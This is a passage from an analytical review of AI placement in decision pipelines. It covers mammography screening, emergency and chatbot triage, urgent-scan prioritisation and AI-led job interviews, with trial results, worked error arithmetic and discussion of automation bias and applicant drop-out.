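| Second reader for agreed negatives | −37% | no change | −12.2% |
| Both together | −31% | +10.4% | −0.8% |

The safety net produced all of the extra detection, and the second-reader role produced all of the saving. One placement added about as many recalls as the other removed. The saving is 31% if one arbitrator reviews each case, but would be 19% with three.

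The Scottish net found 11 cancers in 1,345 second looks, or one per 122, compared with one per 11 for the German net. Two differences could explain the gap. The German alert appeared after a single radiologist had passed the scan, while the Scottish one came after two readers and any arbitration, when fewer cancers were left to find. The Scottish cut-off was also much looser, flagging 12% of women after they had been passed, while the German software rated only 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious.

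The Scottish readers completed most of their second looks at flagged cases within 30 seconds, and found three of the 11 cancers in these 848 cases. As in London, their most common reason for deciding against a recall was that earlier images showed no change.

A safety net can also send women for a different test instead of having people re-examine the same image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women with negative mammograms whom an AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. MRI can show a tumour that people can't see on the mammogram, so this design depends less on people agreeing with the software. The comparison shows the value of MRI for women the AI selected, but not whether the AI selects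 them better than another method would.

### Several placements on the same scans

The Danish simulation in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* gives the clearest comparison of the two reader positions. The software used the same cut-off in both positions, but only replacing the second reader measurably reduced detection, by about 32 of the programme's 2,033 cancers. The results differed because the second readers in this programme were more experienced and more accurate than the first. In a service that assigns readers at random, the two placements should give similar results.

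The software also made different mistakes than people did. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared the software with first readers on the same Danish scans, using a cut-off that matched the first readers' specificity. Of the cancers detected at screening, the software found 1,156 and the first readers found 1,252. But the software flagged 117 interval cancers, compared with the first readers' 39. The comparison of screen-detected cancers favours people, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if people found it.

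In the third Danish arrangement, the software cleared scans with scores below 3.36 out of 100 and recalled women with scores above 95.29, with no human reading in either case. The original readers' decisions stood for the rest. This arrangement found about 27 more cancers than double reading. Clearing low scores can only lose cancers, and the middle group's results did not change, so the entire gain must come from the software's recalls, which no arbitrator could overrule.

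That advantage may be smaller in practice. The simulation counts an interval cancer as found if the software would have recalled the woman, but a recall helps only if further tests find the tumour. The London results suggest that the software sometimes flags a woman who has cancer but marks the wrong spot. The simulation also assumes that people would read the middle group's mammograms as they did before, despite the change in prevalence.

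A simulation with 149,105 screenings from Victoria, Australia, compared similar arrangements and then added the effects of people following the software. Without those effects, the changes from ordinary double reading were:

| Arrangement | Human readings | Cancers found | Needless recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software replaces one of the two readers | −48% | +33 | −354 |
| Software decides very low and very high scores | −81% | +25 | −779 |
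| One reader for low scores, two for high scores | −46% | −35 | +425 |

The design in the last row resembles MASAI's sorting without its marks, and it made more errors of both kinds than double reading. MASAI found more cancers than double reading with no loss of specificity. The software and the programmes differ, but this suggests that MASAI's gain came from what the software showed the readers, which more than made up for the missing second reader.

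The simulation then let readers change their answers to match the software's in up to half of their disagreements. If they did so only when the software was right, the sorting arrangement matched double reading once they corrected 15% of those cases. If they did so only when it was wrong, the arrangement's sensitivity fell to about 73%, compared with nearly 80% for double reading. If they deferred to the software as often when it was right as when it was wrong, which is how the simulation represents automation bias, the results barely changed. Every reader in the sorting arrangement sees the software's output, so their skill in using it affects every scan.

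When the software replaced one reader, the results depended much less on that skill, because only the arbitrator sees the output. Arbitrators could wrongly give way in about 30% of disagreements before the arrangement found fewer cancers than double reading. But the simulated arbitrators recognised 97.5% of the cancers that reached them, a rate taken from disagreements between two people. Real arbitrators in London kept only a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers in the AI arm, so the first row of the table is probably too favourable.

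Cost can change the ranking again. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women from the age of 50. Adding software to two human readers gave the largest health gain per woman but was not worth its cost by the usual British standard. Replacing one reader with software met that standard, and replacing both was the most cost-effective option. That last result depends heavily on the accuracy figures in the model, because no person would be left to catch the software's mistakes.

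### How much depends on the cut-off

Different cut-offs can produce differences between studies that look like effects of placement. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues kept the software in the same place, as both second reader and safety net, and changed only the cut-offs. Three stricter combinations of cut-offs reduced recalls by 2.9% to 5.6%, compared with 0.8% for a less strict one, and saved 33% to 36% of readings, compared with 31%. They still raised detection by 8.5% to 9.4%.

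The Danish comparison set its cut-offs so that each arrangement saved about half of the reading, which is fair on workload. But it set them on the same scans it used for the results, which tends to overstate the software's performance.

The same cut-off can also catch different shares of cancers in different places. Bergan and colleagues used the same software for two centres in Norway's national screening programme. It gave the top score to 94.8% of the screen-detected cancers in Stavanger but 85.6% in Bergen, so a safety net set at that score would miss a much larger share of these cancers in Bergen.

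The software's performance can also drift over time. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes running Google's software in the background at 12 London sites. The incoming scans differed from the older ones used to set the cut-off, so the team had to adjust it. In Scotland, the software flagged 14.6% of women for recall during the live evaluation, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues think an update to the mammography machines may be one reason. The supplier had recommended recalibrating the software before the evaluation, but there was no time.

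## Evidence from emergency triage and urgent scans

A screening mammogram can usually wait a few days for a reader. In emergency care, a correct decision can come too late to help, so the order in which people see cases matters too. *Triage* means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In emergency departments, a nurse usually does this when patients arrive, using a scale such as the five-level Emergency Severity Index, where level 1 is the most urgent. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* describes the harm from two kinds of error. *Under-triage*, giving a patient too low a priority, can delay treatment for serious illness. *Over-triage*, giving a patient too high a priority, uses up staff and beds and worsens crowding for everyone else.

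### How harm grows in a queue

A model that only re-orders a queue removes nobody from it, but wrongly giving a patient low priority can still cause serious harm. Suppose one doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient and has eight people waiting when a ninth arrives with a dangerous illness that is easy to overlook. The ninth patient goes first if the model flags them correctly, but waits two hours if the doctor sees people in order of arrival.

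If triage wrongly gives the patient a low priority, they wait for the eight people ahead and also for every flagged patient who arrives in the meantime. Each flagged arrival adds 15 minutes, during which more may arrive, so the wait is

120 minutes / (1 − 0.25 × flagged arrivals per hour).

Suppose also that the patient's risk of lasting damage rises by one percentage point in the first hour, two in the second, three in the third, and so on.

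| Flagged arrivals per hour | Wait after under-triage | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 hours | 3 points |
| 1 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 points |
| 2 | 4 hours | 10 points |
| 3 | 8 hours | 36 points |
| 4 | the doctor never reaches the patient | no limit |

When the wait doubles from two hours to four, the harm more than triples. Over-triage adds to the harm because it flags more arrivals. In the last row, the queue effectively becomes an early screen.

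When every case takes the same time, re-ordering moves waiting from some patients to others without shortening the average wait, so the benefit depends on choosing the right patients to see sooner.

### Chatbots that advise patients at home

A chatbot that advises a worried person at home does so before any clinician is involved. If it wrongly tells them to wait and they do, the health service may never learn of the mistake.

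OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. For emergencies, 33 of its 64 answers (52%) were not urgent enough. For patients who could safely stay at home, 83 of 128 answers (65%) were too urgent, although none recommended the emergency department.

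The 52% figure is based on only four written cases, covering two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test, none of the chatbot's 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, under-triaged the patient. The chatbot seems to have had trouble with illnesses that are getting worse but are not yet severe. Its answers about asthma identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but gave it little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

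Irrelevant details also affected the results. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal laboratory results.

#### How much depends on the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the cases in the words a patient might use and let the models answer freely instead of choosing a letter. On the four emergency cases, under-triage varied widely:

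| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters | 21% |

With patient wording, every free-text "miss" was advice to see a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring kept only the main recommendation from such a plan and counted it as a miss. About 60% of all free-text answers to patient wording made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

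This makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in emergencies. But the answer format doesn't explain everything. When the asthma case gave symptoms only, the six models chose the emergency department in four of 12 answers with the original format, and in none of the 12 free-text answers to the patient's own words. A doctor who reviewed the answers doubted that this patient needed emergency care, so these results may reflect disagreement between doctors more than errors by the models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. The models they tested also gave new answers in each format, so some of the differences may reflect changes in the advice as well as in its scoring.

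Other tests have found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, found under-triage rates in high-risk cases of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on only 50 answers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. Some of this spread is because the studies defined the errors differently.

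A chatbot's stated confidence may be useless for deciding which cases to send to a nurse. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in every answer, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high". These included the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so sending only the lower-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of the 23.

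#### The model alone and the model with a user

Written cases supply all the relevant facts at once, which patients rarely do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

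The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average when researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than a control group without the models, and they were worse than the control group at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The first loss came when participants left out symptoms, as they often did. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. The second loss came at the end, when fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The models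 had mentioned about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

The participants were not ill, and the models are now old. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, 37% of free-text answers to prompts in patient wording included a direct question to the patient. Researchers still need to test with real users whether people answer such questions and act on the final advice. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results predicted the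 real results poorly.

Real patients may also ignore good advice. In one study covered by the systematic review, 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, so the figure doesn't separate over-triage from good advice that patients ignored.

### Software beside the triage nurse

A triage nurse can examine the patient, ask follow-up questions and reject the software's suggestion. The software is therefore a late adviser for the triage decision, even though triage comes early in the patient's visit.

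Nurses make many mistakes when they triage patients without a model. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates between 14.5% and 33%. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same priority as a physician to 53.1% of about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o matched the physician for 76.1%, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The physician can also be wrong, but these figures suggest that a good model could help.

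The largest evaluation of such a tool in use covers three US emergency departments and first appeared in NEJM AI in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, used data from that evaluation for a follow-up on costs. The software uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the chances of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It converts these estimates into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5, and the nurse sees the level and the reasons for it within seconds.

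The departments introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and the 180 days after the software's introduction at each site, covering 170,723 visits. Nurses placed 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and 39.7% in the middle level, down from 48.8%. Patients in the least urgent levels can go to a fast-track area, while those in the middle typically wait longest. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute a reduction of about 16 minutes (5%) to the software.

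The time saving seems to come mainly from reducing over-triage. But some of the extra low-priority patients may have been seriously ill. Visit length doesn't measure this, so a department would have to count how many of them later needed intensive care or urgent surgery.

The departments also handled 9.6% more visits after the change, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the time saved. If beds were the limit, 5% shorter visits would make room for only about 5% more patients, so the software probably explains at most about half of the increase. The comparison was not randomised, and four of the eight authors work for medical-technology companies.

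*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger effects from a randomised comparison. The study divided 18,000 adults in Türkiye equally between an AI-supported system and two standard triage scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with one of these scales, the Manchester Triage System, and the complication rate was 4.42% compared with 10.25%. Triage only affects when and where patients are treated, so for the mortality result to be right, better triage would have had to prevent more than half of the deaths under the Manchester system. That seems unlikely, and other hospitals should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

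Combining a nurse's judgment with a model's doesn't always improve on the model. *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a study of 46,912 visits to six New York emergency departments, where nurses and a model each predicted whether a patient would need admission. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions and the model 70.8%, but adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results. The nurses and the model may have missed the same patients, or the nurses' yes-or-no predictions may have left out most of what they knew. Predicting admission is also a different task from deciding who is in immediate danger.

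### Moving urgent scans up the queue

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Without treatment, more than 30% of patients die. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, studies 117,063 scans for suspected clots at eight sites of a US hospital system, which introduced detection software between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading list and shows the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

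In practice, the software hardly ever changed the order in which radiologists read scans. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, too late to move it up the queue. Although the hospitals had bought the software to reorder their queue, its alerts served mainly as late advice to radiologists.

The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with clots, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. Death rates were roughly unchanged. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the number of scans had grown by 16%, so the software may have prevented longer delays, but there is no sign that it sped up diagnosis.

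#### Agreement with positive and negative results

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the negative results more readily, but the rarity of clots could produce a gap like this without any difference in trust. If 10% of patients have a clot, and two readers who never see each other's answers each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the second will agree with 75% of the first one's positives and 97% of the negatives. In the actual data, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Radiologists rejected the software's positive result in 1.7% of all scans and diagnosed a clot it had not flagged in 1.6%.

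Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, which would be automation bias.

We can't tell from the rejection rate which of these explanations is right. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags are correct. In the first year, radiologists reject the 10 wrong flags and 20 correct ones, for a total of 30. By the second year, they reject only 12.

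| | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second year, after learning | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Second year, after general deference | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The rejection rate is the same under both explanations, and errors fall under both because most flags in the example are correct. But under general deference, six patients per 100 flags are diagnosed with a clot they don't have, and may take blood thinners for it. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital would need experts to re-read a sample of flagged scans without seeing the flags, including scans where the radiologist agreed with the flag. The study had no diagnosis other than the radiologists' own reports.

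Radiologists with similar rejection rates also used the software differently. The researchers recorded how often each moved the cursor over the software's marked image. Those who did this least and those who did it most both accepted about 81% of positive flags, while those in the second-highest quarter accepted 91%. The first group may have been ignoring the software and the second checking it closely, but a manager couldn't tell that from agreement rates alone.

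Follow-up scans provide little additional evidence. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those for whom the radiologist had rejected the software's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the follow-up scan in 31%, and neither found one in 65%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 people, and some clots could have formed or dissolved between scans.

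### A faster report in a slow pathway

Re-ordering had a better chance of helping in the British LungIMPACT trial, where X-rays often waited a day or more for a report. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts. The software moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting list on randomly chosen days and left the order unchanged on the others. The people writing the reports could see the software's marks on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of the order.

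| Median time from X-ray | Order unchanged | Suspicious X-rays first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but none of the later differences was statistically significant. With 558 lung cancers, the trial could have missed a modest change in time to diagnosis, since the confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower. A large effect is unlikely, because even if all 13 hours had carried through to diagnosis, the wait of about six and a half weeks would have shortened by little more than 1%.

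A faster X-ray report often brings the CT forward by less time than it saves. If a hospital scans these patients on Tuesdays and Fridays and fills its list a week ahead, a patient whose report arrives on Monday morning instead of Monday night still gets the same appointment. In England, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025, while the national pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of an abnormal X-ray. Only about 240 patients in each arm of the trial had a CT within 72 hours.

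An earlier trial also changed the later steps. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately, and patients with suspicious results went for a CT scan the same day. Median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 cancers. Together, the two trials suggest that a hospital should find out where patients wait longest before buying software to shorten one of the waits. If the longest wait is for a CT scan, flagging suspicious X-rays faster helps only when a CT slot is free.

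LungIMPACT also shows that a missed finding delays diagnosis far more than a slow report does. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the report and the software found something abnormal, and 106 days for the 53 cancers where only the software did. A safety net for these patients might therefore achieve more than re-ordering, but it would have to handle many false alarms. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 X-rays where the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. Some of the 53 cancers may also have been invisible on the X-ray, and the software may have flagged something else.

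### Ranking by diagnosis or by urgency

When scans wait in a long queue and treatment can follow quickly, how the model ranks them matters. The obvious method is to have the model predict a diagnosis, then look up its urgency. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes research by Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem that compared this method with training a model to assign the priority directly.

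A diagnosis-first ranking, which orders scans by their likeliest diagnosis, can put the wrong patient first because it leaves out less likely but more dangerous conditions. Say an hour's delay does 20 units of harm to a patient with a collapsed lung, 5 to one with pneumonia, and 1 to one with bronchitis. The model gives scan A a 60% chance of bronchitis and a 40% chance of a collapsed lung. It gives scan B a 90% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of being normal. Ranking by the likeliest diagnosis puts B first, because pneumonia is more urgent than bronchitis. But the expected harm from an hour's delay is 8.6 units for A and 4.5 for B, so A should go first.

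Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem found that the two methods do equally well only if the model's diagnoses are always correct. They then simulated each method sorting 112,120 chest X-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. Clinicians had ranked the urgency of 13 lung conditions. Ranking directly by priority reduced the total cost of waiting by more than 30%.

That figure weights each patient's wait by urgency, so it doesn't mean that waits became 30% shorter. The simulation also couldn't show whether patients would have received treatment sooner, which LungIMPACT suggests is far from certain. In the small example, a diagnosis-first system could avoid the mistake by keeping all its probabilities and weighting them by the harm of delay. If doctors later decide that a condition is more urgent than they thought, they can change its weight without the retraining that a model trained on priority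 alone would need.

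## Evidence from hiring

Errors are harder to see in hiring than in medicine, because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed and have no agreed test of who is suitable. An engineer may write excellent code and leave after six months, or do well under one manager and badly under the next. Researchers therefore have to choose a proxy for suitability, and the field experiments below use three: passing a final interview, still being in the job after 30 days, and finding any new job within a year. An applicant could easily succeed on one and fail on another, so effect sizes can't be compared between studies that use different proxies.

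Employers use models most in the early stages of hiring, where errors are hardest to see. The ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* reports that employers tended to automate the steps before applicants deal with a person, mainly for graduate roles and jobs that attract many applicants.

### One AI interview in two positions

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with the same AI interview. The software asks about the skills a job requires, follows up on the answers, and then writes a report that rates each skill from "not familiar" to "senior".

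The first experiment tested the report as late-stage advice to recruiters choosing a shortlist. Of 4,323 people who applied for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed the interview. The researchers divided them at random between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score, and the other saw the report as well. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which group had chosen them. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

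The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 34. The interval is wide because only 140 people reached the final interview. Aka and colleagues also give an adjusted estimate of 28.7 points, but this compares finalists with similar résumés, and the report had changed which résumés the recruiters chose. The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to buy the report.

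The report probably helped because the résumés no longer separated the applicants. The highest résumé score in each job was 96.5, and finalists chosen without the report averaged 92.1. Recruiters who had the report chose people whose résumé scores were 5.6 points lower but who had demonstrated better skills. Some résumés were also misleading. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the software rated "not familiar". An independent developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the software's skill ratings and was stricter in every disagreement. Unlike the model in the chest X-ray experiment, the report gave recruiters evidence they didn't already have.

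In the second experiment, applicants on the AI track had to take the interview first, and recruiters in practice ignored the roughly 75% who never completed it. Of the 35 finalists from this track, 54% passed the final interview, compared with 34% of the 35 from the ordinary track. This 20-point difference has a standard error of 11.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 43. When the researchers randomly shuffled the finalists between the two tracks, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time. Recruiters on the AI track also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, which alone could have added up to 4.5 points.

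The two experiments can't show which position is better. They covered different jobs and applicant pools, and Aka and colleagues say the samples are too small for a reliable comparison. The first experiment also leaves out losses from drop-out, because it included only people who had already completed the interview.

Two of the study's four authors work for micro1, the company that developed the interview. The study has no data on how anyone performed after being hired. The software and the hiring manager both judged people by how they answered questions, so someone who interviews well could pass both and still be an ordinary engineer. The benefit may also be smaller for experienced staff. In the platform's older records, the researchers measured how often a prediction ranked a person who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the report raised this from 62% to 79% for junior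 roles and from 78% to 86% for other roles.

### Software asks the questions and people decide

A much larger trial changed only who conducted the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human recruiter and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. A human recruiter then made each hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a language and reasoning test. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 applications were eligible, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to a person or to the AI.

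Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to start and stay for at least a month. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Offers rose by 12% and the number of people still in work after 30 days rose by 17%, so each offer produced about 4% more lasting hires. This suggests that recruiters weren't simply more generous to people the AI had interviewed, because the extra hires should then have been weaker and more likely to leave. Retention is better evidence of quality than a final interview can give, but 30 days is short and the figure doesn't measure how well people handled customers.

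The trial's design makes the AI's own contribution harder to isolate, because recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, whereas in the AI group the interviewer and the judge were always separate. Recruiters might also have made better decisions when judging a colleague's interview, but the trial had no group in which they did so. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the benefit to consistency. Differences in how recruiters conduct interviews add noise to the information they collect, and the AI reduced that noise while still adapting to each applicant.

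The recruiters had expected worse results from the AI, with about 60% predicting lower-quality interviews, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* In their decisions, they gave less weight to AI-led interviews than to their own and relied more on the language test. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that reviewing the AI's interviews also took them about twice as long, so the firm saved less labour than the number of automated interviews suggests. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm after the study ended.

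### Applicants who drop out

The formulas for combining stages assume that every case a stage passes on reaches the next one. In hiring, unlike in reading mammograms, this assumption can fail because applicants can withdraw.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and told all 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage. They randomly assigned each applicant a next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, some had to book a live video interview, and most had to record answers to preset questions without an interviewer.

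| Share who continued | Confirm interest | Live interview | Recorded interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Top quarter by CV score | 89% | 70% | 40% |
| Top tenth by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

Only 94 people were in the live group, so its lower rows are based on very few applicants. Recorded interviews deterred the best-qualified applicants, as Avery and colleagues stress, but they deterred everyone else at about the same rate. The recorded interview therefore more than halved the pool without making its qualifications on paper much better or worse. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it, so their share of the pool fell.

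Recorded interviews seem to have put applicants off more than AI scoring did. Completion was three percentage points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than a person, would score their answers, but that difference could be due to chance. In a companion experiment, 606 people with suitable backgrounds read an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. Those invited to a recorded interview thought that the employer had invited more competitors and that the process was less fair.

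Drop-out behaves like an extra stage in front of the interview. If a share *c* of suitable applicants complete it, and a share *d* of the others do, then the stage as a whole has

Se = *c* × Se1

Sp = 1 − *d*(1 − Sp1),

where Se1 and Sp1 are the sensitivity and specificity among people who complete the interview. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 100 of them suitable, and that the interview has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% among those who take it.

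| Suitable applicants who complete | Others who complete | Suitable passed | Others passed | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 36 | 72 | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 27 | 72 | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 45 | 72 | 38% |

In the second row, the stage's true sensitivity is 36%, but an employer that looks only at the people who pass sees no problem, because they are just as good as those in the first row. Sixty suitable applicants drop out, and the model wrongly rejects another four. Improving the model's sensitivity to 95% would recover two suitable applicants, while raising completion to 50% would recover nine.

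Aka and colleagues' data point towards the second row. People who completed their interview had résumé scores only 1.4 points higher than those who didn't. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Once the researchers controlled for these, a person's predicted chance of passing the interview had no clear relationship with dropping out either.

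Motivation may matter more. Five months later, 22.4% of those who had completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who hadn't. The figure was 21.1% even among those who failed the interview. This counts against the idea that the strongest applicants dropped out because they had better offers, although the researchers looked up only finalists and people with the highest résumé scores.

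A smaller share of applicants dropped out in the Philippine trial, where 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. The voice agent held a real conversation, and the alternative was another interview rather than a click on a link. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person, so offering the choice also sorts applicants. Jabarian and Henkel calculated their offer rates over everyone assigned to each group, so their result already includes the people who gave up, whereas Aka and colleagues' pass rates cover only finalists and exclude drop-outs.

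Whether drop-out matters to an employer depends on how many suitable people apply. An employer with 35 places and thousands of good applicants can lose most of them and still fill the places well, but an employer looking for one of a handful of specialists can't. Either can measure the loss by sending a random share of applicants straight to a recruiter, as the ordinary track did in Aka and colleagues' second experiment. The AI interview also takes applicants' time, whether or not drop-out hurts the employer. The researchers estimated that it cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82 but took 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or about 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved.

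### Whose scores predict later careers

Avery and colleagues also had 1,019 recorded interviews scored twice, once by four professional recruiters who watched or listened to the answers and once by a commercial AI tool that read the transcripts. A year later the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn and checked who had a new job or role.

About 44% did. The figure was about 51% among people whose AI score was one standard deviation above average and about 37% among those one standard deviation below. For the recruiters' scores, the figures were 48% and 40%. When the analysis included both scores, the recruiters' added almost nothing to the AI's, much as nurses' predictions added nothing to the model's in the New York admissions study.

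The AI's advantage is easy to overstate. Its score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. When the analysis included both scores, their effects differed by 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the difference could be due to chance. Finding a job is also a loose measure of ability, because it depends on how hard people look and what they will accept. The result may also be partly circular. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform that supplied the tool, so some employers who later hired these applicants may have relied on the same scores.

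The recruiters' predictions may have been weaker partly because they anchored, forming an opinion early in each interview and keeping it. Their ratings of the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their ratings of each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. A real general ability would also make the ratings similar, but then the later ratings should still have improved the prediction a little, and the recruiters' later ratings barely did.

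The two sets of scores also produced different shortlists. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. These shares describe only people who completed the recording. If an employer replaced live interviews with recorded ones scored by AI, more women would drop out, but the employer would then pick more of those who remained.

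### When recruiters override a score, and when they follow it

Recruiters who receive a score can make the same two mistakes as doctors. *Discretion in Hiring*, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, studies the first mistake among managers who could overrule a job test. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the score hired people who stayed for less time than the people the test would have selected. If the managers had been acting on useful information that the test didn't capture, their hires should have stayed at least as long. However, a manager might sensibly prefer someone more productive who will leave sooner, and length of service doesn't measure productivity.

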